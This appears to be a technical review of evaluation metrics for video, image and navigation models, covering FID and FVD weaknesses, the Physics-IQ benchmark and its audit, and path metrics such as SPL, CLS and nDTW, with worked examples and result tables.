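If a benchmark already has multiple-choice options, a language model can match each written answer to the closest option instead of rating it, as in the audit. The score is then ordinary accuracy, without a rating scale or cut-off.

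Some answers fit none of the options, or fit several equally well. "She makes herself a drink" could match both "she pours the water into the mug" and "she fetches the milk". In the audit, the matcher abstained on 3.2% to 20.6% of answers, depending on the benchmark and system, and each abstention counted as an error.

This rule can account for much of an apparent loss. On Video-MME-v2, Deep Video Discovery scored 45.0% with options and 34.1% with matching, but the matcher abstained on 20.6% of its answers, and 43% of the matched answers were right. Abstentions account for less of the drop for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which scored 68.2% with options, 49.3% with matching, and about 55% on the matched answers. Excluding abstentions overstates accuracy, since vague answers are probably wrong more often. A benchmark should therefore report the abstention rate beside the accuracy.

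### Two models with the same score and different errors

Even if a judge agreed perfectly with people, a single number per model would not show what kinds of errors each model made, which the corrections in the October 2026 study do. In the table, the accepted overviews and the rewrites cover the 172 clips on which all six models had a verdict, and the error columns cover all the captions.

| Model | Overviews accepted | Captions with a factual error | Captions with an omission | Captions with badly placed windows | Captions with a window rewritten almost completely |
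|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 72.7% | 24.9% | 16.6% | 12.4% | 5.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.1% | 36.4% | 14.4% | 14.4% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 30.3% | 23.9% | 18.1% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.1% | 46.4% | 19.3% | 6.8% | 14.0% |

The difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B in accepted overviews is too small to be reliable, but Qwen's output contains far more false statements, while Gemini's leaves more out and divides the video worse. Someone who searches a video library by time might prefer Qwen, and someone who needs true statements would prefer Gemini. Qwen3.8-Max and Muse Spark 1.2 are also about even on accepted overviews, but Muse's captions needed a near-complete rewrite of a window almost three times as often as Qwen3.8-Max's.

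The result also depends on how closely people read. Annotators recorded camera errors, such as describing a camera movement as a moving object, in 2.7% of captions when they judged the overview and in 12.8% when they judged each window. This is partly because each window has a field for the camera, so the model must make a claim about it. Other errors were also 1.5 to 2.8 times as common when annotators judged each window. Of the overviews that annotators accepted, 35% came with at least one window that the same annotator rejected. A judge that reads only the overview would miss the errors in those windows.

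One annotator corrected each caption in the study, and the reviewer who checked the work had seen the annotator's verdict, so we don't know how often two independent annotators would have agreed. The last column of the table measures the size of the correction, so changing "appeared" to "disappeared" would count as a minor repair even though it reverses the meaning.

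## What does FID say about whether a predicted image or video is right?

A model can also answer "what happens next?" by generating a picture or a video. The usual metric for generated pictures is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of them with a set of real ones. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it, and *CADMA* (2026) still calls it the dominant metric of its kind. Lower is better. The calculation has three steps:

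1. Run every picture through Inception-v3, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and keep the 2,048 numbers it computes just before it picks a class. These are the picture's features.
2. For each set, calculate the mean μ of every feature and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. These define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, one for the real pictures (r) and one for the generated pictures (g).
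3. Calculate the distance between the two Gaussians:

FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With one feature instead of 2,048, the formula becomes:

FID = (difference between the means)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

FID can give the same score to different errors. Suppose brightness is the only feature. If the real pictures have a mean of 0 and the generated ones a mean of 1, with equal spread, the generated pictures are too bright and FID is 1. If both means are 0 but the standard deviation is 1 for the real pictures and 2 for the generated ones, the generated pictures are too varied and FID is again 1. *CADMA* similarly objects that a better FID doesn't show whether a model's pictures are more realistic, more varied or both.

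Sampat and colleagues list two other common metrics for images, and video has its own version of FID:

- Inception Score uses the same network but no real pictures. As *D-Judge* (2024) explains, it is high when the network is confident about the class of each picture and the pictures as a whole are diverse.
- R-precision tests whether a generated picture fits its description. A model ranks a pool of descriptions by how well they match the picture, and the score is the share of the first *R* places that hold the *R* correct ones. With one correct description it equals recall@1.
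- Fréchet video distance (FVD) applies the FID formula to features of whole clips. They usually come from I3D, a network that recognises human actions.

### The right pictures for the wrong questions

The mean and covariance of a set don't depend on which picture belongs to which question. Suppose a benchmark asks for the next frame of three clips: the woman with the boiled kettle, a footballer running up to a ball, and a child leaning over a birthday cake. A model generates the water being poured, the kick and the smoking candles. If a program shuffles these pictures so that each clip gets one meant for another, every prediction is wrong, but FID stays the same because the set hasn't changed.

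*Conditional Frechet Inception Distance* (Soloveitchik, Diskin and colleagues, 2021) describes this failure in general terms. A model can ignore its input, "just shuffle the outputs" and still be at distance zero from the real data. Better features wouldn't help, because FID compares whole sets of outputs. *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation* (2020) points out that Inception Score has the same weakness. R-precision avoids it by checking each image against its own description.

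In *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs*, DeVries, Romero and colleagues (2019) tested whether FID detects images that don't match their instructions. They copied a set of 10,000 synthetic images of simple shapes and swapped the instructions of 30% of the copies between images that differed in one attribute. For example, an image with its shape at position 4 got the instruction for position 7. FID stayed constant however large the mismatch became.

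Trained models can fail this way too. Soloveitchik and colleagues compared two models on pictures of faces and found that MUNIT produced more realistic images than Pix2pix, and that its images as a set were closer to the real ones. But MUNIT completely ignored the input picture.

### Metrics that check the match

If the inputs fall into a few classes, such as cats and dogs, researchers can calculate a separate FID for each class. In temporal prediction, however, each clip is a separate input, usually with only one recorded future, and one picture is not enough to fit a Gaussian.

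DeVries and colleagues instead join each picture's features to a list of numbers describing its input, then apply the FID formula to the joined lists. They call the result the Fréchet joint distance. Swapping pictures between two inputs changes how the features and the input numbers vary together, so the distance can detect the swap, but only if the input numbers contain the relevant information. When those numbers recorded only the shape's class, the distance also stayed constant while the positions were wrong.

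Conditional FID (CFID), the metric that Soloveitchik and colleagues propose, is the average distance between the real and the generated pictures that could follow the same input. It avoids the need for many pictures per input by assuming that the expected features change linearly with the input. With one number for each input and one for each picture, it is the sum of three terms:

- the squared difference between the means
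- the squared difference between the two covariances with the input, divided by the variance of the input
- the squared difference between the standard deviations that remain once the input is known

A paired measure instead compares each generated picture with the recorded one. The simplest is mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the two. The next table shows all three metrics for an invented case in which the inputs and the real pictures have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

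| Future | What the model generates | FID | CFID | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the input | The recorded picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed by the input | The recorded pictures, shuffled among the inputs | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Unrelated to the input | Pictures as varied as the real ones | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unrelated to the input | The average picture every time | 1 | 1 | 1 |

MSE gives the same score to the shuffled pictures, which are wrong, and the varied ones, which are as plausible as the recorded future. It also rates a model that always produces the average above one that produces plausible variety. For the tea clip, the average might be a blur of pouring the water and fetching the milk, which is not a possible future. Soloveitchik and colleagues conclude that MSE is useful when the input determines the answer and misleading otherwise.

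Two other paired measures are common. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts MSE on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(largest possible pixel value² ÷ MSE)

Higher PSNR is better. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 decibels and an MSE of 0.001 gives 30. LPIPS compares the two pictures by features from a neural network instead of by pixels, to better match what people see as similar. Both scores get worse when the answers are shuffled, but they are also poor for a flawless picture of the woman fetching milk if the recording shows her pouring the water.

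CFID handles that case better, but it is still one number for a whole set. It can't identify which predictions were wrong.

### What a lower FID means

FID can also mislead as a measure of how good pictures look, partly because the estimate depends on sample size. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) compared the training and test sets of CIFAR-10, which are both real photographs from one collection and should have an FID near zero. With 10,000 images the estimate was still about 8.1, and it was falling as the sample grew. Two samples never have exactly the same mean and covariance, and the formula squares the differences, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out.

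Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the amount by which FID is too high depends on the model, so one model can score better than another just because its error is smaller. They remove most of the error by calculating FID at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite one. *Demystifying MMD GANs* proposes an alternative, the kernel inception distance (KID), which doesn't have this bias. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, needed more than 20,000 images for a reliable FID of one image generator, while many reasoning benchmarks have only a few hundred questions.

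Jayasumana and colleagues also question FID's assumption that image features follow a Gaussian distribution. Suppose half the pictures in one set have a brightness of −1 and half have a brightness of 1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A second set with a bell-shaped spread of brightness around 0 can have the same mean and standard deviation. FID would then be zero, although no picture in the first set has average brightness. The researchers tested this in two dimensions by moving four clusters further apart while keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed, and the Fréchet distance stayed at 0 throughout. Three statistical tests also rejected the Gaussian assumption for the features of 30,000 photographs from COCO, a standard reference set.

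Jayasumana and colleagues compared two versions of Muse, an image generator that refines its pictures in steps. One version ran all its steps and the other stopped early. For each of 1,633 prompts, three people rated the pair of pictures. The researchers propose a metric called CMMD, which uses features from CLIP and a distance that doesn't assume the features follow a Gaussian distribution.

| | All steps | Stopped early | Better by this measure |
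|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred by raters | 92.5% | 6.9% | All steps |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 | Stopped early |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 | All steps |

The comparison isn't exact, because FID was computed on pictures generated from COCO captions, while the raters saw pictures generated from other prompts. In a second test without this mismatch, the researchers replaced 20% of the codes that make up each generated picture with random ones. The pictures became visibly worse, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02.

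When Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses more steps, its pictures score higher on ImageReward, a measure of individual picture quality, but its FID against COCO gets worse. Lee and Kim (2026) offer an explanation in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* They split FID into contributions from separate directions in the feature space and found that two-thirds of the increase lay along one direction, which runs from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single subject. With more steps, the pictures drifted towards simple compositions, while COCO photographs tend to be cluttered. The worse FID therefore mostly reflected a real difference in composition rather than lower quality.

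The choice of reference set therefore affects the result. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* compared six reference sets. As the pictures improved, FID also tended to improve with concentrated sets, but it could get worse with more dispersed ones.

FID remains useful for comparing versions of one generator against a fixed reference set that resembles the pictures the generator is meant to produce. The number of images and the resizing method must also stay the same, because resizing and compression alone can change the score, as *TRIG* (2026) notes. FID reliably detects crude damage such as noise and blur. It can also reveal that a model keeps producing nearly the same picture, which someone inspecting pictures one at a time could miss.

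### Videos that barely move

FVD inherits these problems and can also give too little weight to flicker. Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, distorted real videos in two ways. One set had the same distortion in every frame of a video, and the other had distortion that changed from frame to frame, so the videos flickered. The individual frames were about equally bad in both sets, with FIDs that differed by at most 1.1%, but the flicker raised FVD by 3.6% to 35.7%, depending on the dataset. In another example, flickering videos with slightly milder distortion had a better FVD (310.5) than steady ones (317.1), although most people would find the steady ones closer to the originals.

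In a harsher test, Ge and colleagues froze generated videos by repeating the first frame 16 times. They then searched 16,384 of these videos for a set of 2,048 with a low FVD.

| Generator and type of video | Moving videos | Frozen videos | Selected frozen videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGAN, time-lapse skies | 157.1 | 230.6 | 115.6 |
| TATS, time-lapse skies | 125.6 | 279.8 | 126.3 |
| DIGAN, human actions | 562.4 | 1,303.1 | 716.0 |

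For the skies, a selection of still pictures matched or beat the FVD of the same model's moving videos, but for human actions it didn't. The search optimised FVD directly, so the test shows how low the score can go without any motion, but not how ordinary models get their scores.

Ge and colleagues also found a naturally occurring case. A version of the generator StyleGAN-V produced long videos whose motion collapsed into repeated patterns, yet its FVD was 172.7, better than the normal version's 190.8. They trace the bias to I3D, which can often recognise an action from the objects in view, such as "playing saxophone" from the saxophone. With features from VideoMAE-v2, a network trained on unlabelled videos, the normal version scored far better, at 332.8 against 616.7.

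In temporal prediction, this bias affects the part of the answer being tested. A video in which tea rises from the mug back into the kettle would still have realistic frames. Changing the features might expose the backward motion, but it would not help if the model answered the football clip with a good tea video.

### Realistic videos with the wrong physics

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduces Physics-IQ, which compares each generated video with a recording of what really happened. Its 396 eight-second videos show 66 physical events, such as falling dominoes and a ball rolling into a rubber duck, with each event filmed twice from each of three angles. A model receives the first three seconds, or only the last frame of that clip, usually with a description of the scene, and generates the next five seconds.

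The cameras don't move, so a program can find the moving areas by looking for pixels that change between frames. It then compares the generated and the real video on four measures:

- Spatial IoU is the overlap (intersection over union) of the areas that move in the two videos, whenever the movement happens.
- Spatiotemporal IoU makes the same comparison frame by frame, so the timing must match too.
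- Weighted spatial IoU also takes account of how much movement there is at each place.
- MSE compares the pixels.

Suppose that in a real video five dominoes fall, one per second, and a rubber duck stops the chain before the other five. If all ten fall in the generated video, spatial IoU is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5. If the right five fall but each is a second late, so that the last one falls after the video ends, spatial IoU is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Spatiotemporal IoU is 0, because the videos never show movement in the same place at the same time.

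Real events also vary, and two takes of the same experiment had an average spatiotemporal IoU of only 0.535. Motamed and colleagues therefore scale the combined score so that a second real take would get 100. The best of the eight models they tested scored 29.5.

To measure realism, they showed Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video of the same event and asked which was generated. Accuracy near 50% means Gemini couldn't tell them apart. The table shows four of the video models. These 2025 results are out of date for current models, but they clearly show the difference between the two qualities.

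| Model | Physics-IQ score | Gemini picked out the generated video |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet, given three seconds | 29.5 | 77.3% |
| Lumiere, given three seconds | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3, given one frame | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| Sora, given one frame | 10.0 | 55.6% |

Sora's videos looked the most realistic but had the lowest physics score. Across all eight models, the correlation between realism and the Physics-IQ score was −0.46, which is not significant (*p* = 0.249). Eight models are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but a single video can look realistic and still get the physics wrong. In one scenario, somebody lowers a burning match into a glass of water. Every frame of Runway Gen 3's video was of high quality, but a candle appeared when the flame touched the water, and the match lit it.

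Sora's score is low partly because it often cut to another shot, although the prompt asked for a static camera. Every pixel that changes in a cut counts as movement, even though the cut has nothing to do with physics.

### An audit of Physics-IQ

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the 198 test videos and their prompts. They found 69 prompts that were wrong, vague or incomplete, and 59 recordings with movement that wasn't part of the experiment, such as a rotating apparatus. They rewrote the prompts, following each company's advice for its own model, and removed the irrelevant movement. They also scaled each video's score by the variation between its own two takes instead of by an average over all videos.

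| Model | Original score | Rank | Revised score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 1 | 32.2 | 3 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 2 | 34.8 | 1 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 3 | 33.4 | 2 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 4 | 25.3 | 6 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 5 | 29.1 | 4 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 6 | 26.5 | 5 |

The two rankings have a Kendall's τ of only 0.46. The new formula by itself did not affect the order, so the differences came from the prompts and the cleaned recordings. Better prompts alone raised Sora 2's score from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because the model stopped moving the camera. Its original score had therefore measured both the physics of its videos and its ability to follow a badly written instruction.

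Sora 2 also changed over time. With the original prompts and scoring, it scored 42.8 points in a single run in October 2025 and 12.7 in April 2026. A closed model's score should therefore be reported with the test date as well as the model's name. By June 2026, the highest score reported on the original benchmark was 62.6, more than twice the best score among the first eight models.

Neither version solves the problem of comparing a prediction with a single recording. Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge that a physically plausible generated video can lose points because it shows a valid outcome other than the recorded one.

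### Checking a generated answer against rules

Some benchmarks avoid that problem by testing whether a video obeys certain rules instead of how closely it matches a recording. VideoPhy and PhyGenBench, both from 2024, use people or a model judge to decide whether a video breaks a physical law. *WorldGuide* uses a model judge in a similar way for plans. Any valid outcome can pass, but Rädsch and colleagues point out that such verdicts don't show where or how badly a video breaks a law. The verdicts are also only as reliable as the judge.

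The same method suits image editing that requires reasoning. An instruction such as "show this mug after it has fallen on a stone floor" has many correct results, so comparing pixels with one reference picture would make little sense. A judge could separately check whether the mug is broken, whether the pieces lie on the floor, and whether the rest of the scene is unchanged. One overall rating would not show which of these the edit got wrong.

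A program can sometimes replace the judge for checking physics. Morpheus (2025) tracks an object through the generated video and tests whether its motion conserves quantities such as energy and angular momentum. It needs an object to track, so it doesn't work for splashes or spreading liquids.

Puzzles are easier to check because the rules are exact. The largest benchmark that Rädsch and colleagues describe has more than 10 million synthetic clips from 200 tasks, including Sudoku and physics. If a model answers a Sudoku with a video, a program can read the digits in the last frame and check the rows, columns and boxes. It must also compare the grid with the first frame, because a model that generates every pixel can produce a valid grid by changing the clues.

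If a model must generate a video of a red dot moving through a maze from the entrance to the exit, the scoring program has to check the whole video. A program that checked only the last frame would accept a dot that went through the walls. Checking the dot's position in every frame would catch a dot that is on a wall, but not one that jumps across a wall between two frames, so the program also has to check the line between each position and the next. The success rate would be the share of mazes solved without a violation.

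## What do success rate and path metrics show about an agent that moves?

The most common metrics for an agent that moves through a building depend mainly on where its route ends. In vision-and-language navigation, the agent receives an instruction such as "go past the library and stop at the kitchen", sees the building through a camera, and moves until it signals that it has finished. Each attempt is an episode. The benchmark stores the goal and a reference path, the route that the instruction describes. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Gu, Stefani and colleagues, 2022) divides the metrics into those about reaching the goal and those about keeping to the path.

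### Where did the agent stop?

Three metrics need only the distance between the agent and the goal, and a threshold, which is usually 3 metres in this field.

- Navigation error = distance from the agent's last position to the goal. How far away did it stop?
- Success = 1 if the navigation error is no greater than the threshold, otherwise 0. Did it stop at the goal? The success rate is the average over all episodes.
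- Oracle success = 1 if any point on the agent's path lies within the threshold, otherwise 0. Was it at the goal at any time?

The oracle success rate is the success rate the agent would have had if it had always stopped at the best point on its path, so a large gap between it and the actual success rate suggests that the agent has trouble stopping in the right place.

*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presents a working group's recommendations for common evaluation rules. An agent should have to give a "done" signal, and an episode without one should count as a failure even if the agent came close. Otherwise an agent that stumbles on the goal gets full credit. The group also recommended measuring distance along the shortest walkable path, because an agent behind a wall may be a metre from the goal in a straight line but a long walk away.

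Not everybody follows these rules. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) defines navigation error by straight-line distance. The 2018 group's default threshold was twice the agent's width, or 0.4 metres for an agent 0.2 metres wide, so success is much harder to achieve than with a 3-metre threshold. *VLNVerse* (2025) defines oracle success differently, counting an episode if the walkable distance from the agent's final position to the goal is below the threshold, which is nearly the ordinary success rate. An agent that walks through the kitchen and stops 6 metres beyond it has oracle success under the usual definition but not under this one.

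### Success weighted by path length

Anderson and colleagues wanted one summary figure that also took account of efficiency. Success weighted by path length (SPL) answers the question "did the agent get there, and how direct was its route?":

SPL = average over all episodes of success × L ÷ max(P, L)

L is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and P is the length of the path the agent took. If half the episodes succeed and the agent takes the shortest path in each of those, SPL is 0.5. SPL is also 0.5 if all the episodes succeed but every path is twice the shortest length. If half succeed and their paths are twice the shortest length, SPL is 0.25.

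SPL therefore equals the success rate multiplied by the average directness of the successful episodes. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives this average directness, which distinguishes the first two cases. The table shows this ratio for *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested current models in Minecraft copies of 30 real places, including Midtown Manhattan and Buckingham Palace. Each of the 180 tasks names 2 to 12 places to visit.

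| Model | Success rate | SPL | SPL ÷ success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.6% | 53.7% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.9% | 50.4% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 35.0% | 7.8% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.7% | 16.9% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 at its low-effort setting completes more tasks than Gemini 3.8 Flash but has less than half its SPL, because it takes much longer routes. Which is better depends on whether route length matters. Claude Opus 5.5 took slightly more direct routes than GPT-6 Astra on the tasks each completed, but Astra completed some tasks that Opus 5.5 failed, and those may be the ones where it is easiest to get lost.

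Path length alone is a poor guide to an agent's performance. Gemini had the shortest average path of any model, 620 blocks against 1,033 for Astra, partly because it spent 52% of its turns in one spot, repeatedly opening the map and handling screenshots.

### What SPL leaves out

In *ObjectNav Revisited*, a second working group (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) set rules for tasks in which an agent must find an object of a given kind, such as a chair, and listed four known problems with SPL.

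**No partial credit.** An agent that travels 30 metres and stops just outside the threshold gets 0, and so does one that never moves.

A success threshold can give scores high variance. Suppose an agent always takes a perfect path, but small wheel errors make it stop just inside the threshold half the time and just outside it the other half. Its episodes are almost identical, yet each scores either 1 or 0. Over 100 episodes, the average has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so two runs of the same agent will often differ by that much.

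**Turning on the spot.** SPL counts the distance an agent travels but not its turns, so an agent can spin round to see the whole room before every step without lowering its score. Wang and colleagues observed that a navigation model called JanusVLN, running on a real robot, tended to turn a full circle before it set off.

Scores aren't comparable across datasets with different path lengths, such as one set in small flats and another in large houses, because the same detour lowers the score more when the shortest path is short. A detour of 1 metre lowers the score to 0.67 if the shortest path is 2 metres long, but only to 0.95 if it is 20 metres long.

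In object search, an agent sent to find a chair can stop at any chair, but L is the distance to the nearest one. An agent that starts beside one chair and walks to another at the far end of the house succeeds with a very low SPL.

Batra and colleagues still kept SPL. They saw inventing a better metric as a separate job from defining the task, and said that whatever metric the field developed later should replace SPL.

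One candidate came a year later from a group that included Batra. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, replace lengths with times:

SCT = success × T ÷ max(C, T)

For a successful run, SCT is T ÷ C, where C is the time the agent took and T is the shortest time in which a robot with the same abilities could have reached the goal. The simulated robot drives at up to 0.25 metres per second and turns at up to 10 degrees per second. If the goal is 5 metres straight ahead, the fastest run takes 20 seconds. An agent that first turns a full circle needs another 36 seconds, so its SCT is 20 ÷ 56 = 0.36, while its SPL is still 1.

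The shortest path isn't always the fastest. A robot that can steer while it drives saves time by taking a corner in a wide curve, but the curve is longer, so SPL scores a robot higher if it stops, pivots and stays close to the wall. On a real robot, the curving agent completed its runs 35% faster than one with the same top speeds that had to stop before each turn.

SCT requires working out the fastest possible run for every episode and every type of robot, and Yokoyama and colleagues had to adapt a motion-planning algorithm to do this. SCT also still has the first two problems on the list, because it multiplies by a success value that is either 0 or 1.

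### The right kitchen by the wrong corridor

The most serious omission is that success rate and SPL don't measure whether the agent followed the instructed route. Suppose a corridor runs in a square around a courtyard, with the front door at one corner and the kitchen at the opposite one, 12 metres away in either direction. The instruction is "turn left, go past the library and stop at the kitchen", because a baby is asleep in the nursery on the right. An agent that turns right, rolls past the nursery and stops at the kitchen has a navigation error of 0, full success and an SPL of 1, even though it ignored most of the instruction. The 2021 survey *Vision-Language Navigation* also notes that a path can get a high SPL merely by reaching the target.

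For some time the main dataset, Room-to-Room (R2R), made this failure hard to notice. Its agents move between fixed viewpoints in 3D scans of real buildings, and every reference path is the shortest route to its goal, usually four to six moves long. An agent that heads efficiently for the goal will therefore nearly always follow the reference path, whether or not it understood the directions.

Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019) built Room-for-Room (R4R) in *Stay on the Path* to separate reaching the goal from following the described path. They joined pairs of R2R paths and their instructions end to end, adding a connecting stretch of path where necessary. The new routes bend, double back and sometimes return to where they began. R4R has 233,613 training instructions and 45,162 for testing in buildings the agent has not seen, according to *Rethinking the Spatial Route Prior in Vision-and-Language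 Navigation* (2021).

On such routes, SPL can give an agent a lower score for following the instructions. If a 20-metre reference path ends 5 metres from its start, an agent that follows it exactly gets an SPL of 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25, while an agent that goes straight to the end gets 1.

### Comparing the whole path

Several metrics compare the agent's path with the reference path. The oldest of those in common use is success weighted by edit distance (SED), which answers the question "did the agent reach the goal by the same moves?":

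SED = success × (1 − edits ÷ number of moves in the longer path)

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the agent's list of moves into the reference list. Each move either matches or doesn't, so an agent that walks parallel to the reference path, half a metre to the side, can get no credit.

Jain and colleagues proposed coverage weighted by length score (CLS), which answers "did the agent pass near every part of the route without wandering off?":

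coverage = average over the reference points of e^(−distance to the agent's path ÷ threshold)

length score = coverage × R ÷ (coverage × R + |coverage × R − P|)

CLS = coverage × length score

R is the length of the reference path, and P is again the length of the agent's path. The length score falls when the agent's path is much longer or much shorter than the part of the reference path it covered.

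CLS doesn't depend on the order in which an agent visits the points on a path. *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (Ilharco, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that must pick up the newspaper at the front door, leave it in the bedroom and come back. If the robot goes to the bedroom before the front door, it covers the same points over the same distance and gets the same CLS, even though it hasn't delivered the newspaper.

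Their own metric, normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW), asks "how close did the agent stay to the route, in the right order?" Dynamic time warping, an old technique from speech recognition, pairs up the points of two paths. Every point gets at least one partner, the first points go together, the last points go together, and the pairs may never run backwards. Among all the pairings that obey these rules, it finds the one with the smallest total distance, called DTW. Then:

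nDTW = e^(−DTW ÷ (number of reference points × threshold))

Suppose the reference path has four points, the agent misses each by 1.5 metres, and the threshold is 3 metres. DTW is 4 × 1.5 = 6, the divisor is 4 × 3 = 12, and nDTW is e^(−6/12) ≈ 0.61, where a perfect match would score 1.

SDTW is success × nDTW, so it is high only when the agent both reaches the goal and keeps to the route. The next table gives all these scores for the agent that passed the nursery and for two others. These two turn left as told, but one stops 6 metres before the kitchen and the other walks 6 metres beyond it. The corridor has a marked point every 3 metres, and the threshold is 3 metres.

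| | Wrong way, right kitchen | Right way, stops short | Right way, walks too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation error | 0 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Success | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oracle success | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SPL | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SED | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLS | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| nDTW | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| SDTW | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

SPL ranks the first agent highest, while nDTW ranks it lowest. SDTW also ranks it highest, though with a score low enough to raise suspicion. If the instruction was meant to keep the agent away from the nursery, the first agent should not rank highest, and only CLS and nDTW order the agents correctly.

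Very different mistakes can also get the same nDTW. If the three places in the newspaper example lie 3 metres apart, the robot that visits them in the wrong order scores 0.61, and so does the robot that stays 1.5 metres to one side of the path all the way. The first robot has failed at its errand, but the second robot's offset probably wouldn't bother anyone.

Ilharco and colleagues describe nDTW as insensitive to how densely the points lie along a path. That holds only if the reference path has at least as many points as the agent's. DTW adds up a distance for every point of the agent's path, but the divisor grows only with the number of reference points. Suppose an agent perfectly follows the corridor's five reference points, which are 3 metres apart, while a program records its position every 0.25 metres. The recorded points between each pair of reference points add 9 metres to DTW, or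 36 in total, and nDTW drops to e^(−36 ÷ 15) = 0.09. Recording the reference path at the same spacing brings nDTW back to 1, so results are comparable only between papers that recorded both paths the same way.

### Do path metrics agree with people?

Ilharco and colleagues asked people to judge paths on randomly generated maps of roughly 15 by 15 points. Each question showed a reference path and five others. Raters were asked to suppose they had told a robot to take the reference path, and to rank the other five by which they would prefer it to take. Nine raters judged 2,525 pairs of paths. For each set of five, the researchers checked which of two metrics had the higher correlation with the rater's ranking.

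| New metric | Compared with | Closer to the raters | Further from the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| nDTW | Navigation error | 254 | 9 |
| nDTW | CLS | 162 | 46 |
| SDTW | Success rate | 219 | 16 |
| SDTW | SPL | 219 | 17 |
| SDTW | SED | 213 | 26 |

nDTW's margins over the other metrics are far too large to be due to chance. But raters were told that the robot had been asked to take a particular path, so metrics that ignore the path were unlikely to do well. The fairest comparison is with CLS, where nDTW won 78% of the sets that weren't tied. The maps also had no rooms or doors, so raters couldn't object to a detour through an unsuitable room. Counting wins shows which metric agrees more with people's judgments, but not how closely either one agrees.

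The researchers also scored three agents on R4R in unfamiliar buildings. One moved at random, one learned from rewards for getting closer to the goal, and one learned from rewards for raising its nDTW.

| Agent | Success rate | SPL | SED | CLS | nDTW | SDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.7 | 2.2 | 16.5 | 22.3 | 18.5 | 4.1 |
| Rewarded for the goal | 28.7 | 15.0 | 9.6 | 33.4 | 26.9 | 11.4 |
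| Rewarded for the path | 28.5 | 21.4 | 9.4 | 35.4 | 30.4 | 12.6 |

Neither success rate nor SED can distinguish the two trained agents. SPL can, but Ilharco and colleagues attribute the difference to path length rather than shape. The agent that learned from nDTW scores better on CLS, nDTW and SDTW. This is expected for nDTW and SDTW, but the CLS result provides some independent support.

SED is success multiplied by a number no greater than 1, so it can't exceed the success rate. Yet Ilharco and colleagues report an SED of 16.5 for the random agent, whose success rate is 13.7. Their R2R results have the same problem, with an SED of 5.8 and a success rate of 5.1 for the random agent. Either they calculated SED in some other way for this agent or the figures contain an error. They treat the random agent's lead over the trained agents, which have SEDs of 9.6 and 9.4, as a mark against SED,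 but it is no evidence against the metric until somebody settles which explanation is right. The objection about parallel paths doesn't depend on this comparison.

On R2R, the random agent had an nDTW of 27.9, about half the trained agents' scores of 54.4 and 58.3. An nDTW of 30 on short routes is therefore barely above chance.

### Keeping to the route without using the instruction

An agent can stay on the reference path while ignoring the instruction, for instance because the corridor has only one obvious way to continue. In *NavBind*, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of routes that share a stretch and then fork. They brought the model to each of 3,252 forks along the recorded route and gave it the full instruction, with the second half describing either one branch or the other. The position, the camera images so far and the first half of the instruction stayed the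 same. They then compared the model's next four actions under the two versions, where each action was a step forward, a turn or a stop.

They also checked whether the model gave the actions for the left branch a higher probability when the instruction said left, and likewise for the right, as a model that uses the instruction should. The last column below shows the percentage of forks where both were true, which would be 25% if the probabilities shifted at random.

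| Model | Reported success rate | Same four actions for both instructions | Probabilities shift the right way for both branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1% | 85.8% | 29.2% |
| FutureNav | 54.5% | 25.5% | 70.6% |
| StreamVLN | 54.4% | 32.4% | 80.4% |
| JanusVLN | 51.4% | 30.8% | 72.9% |

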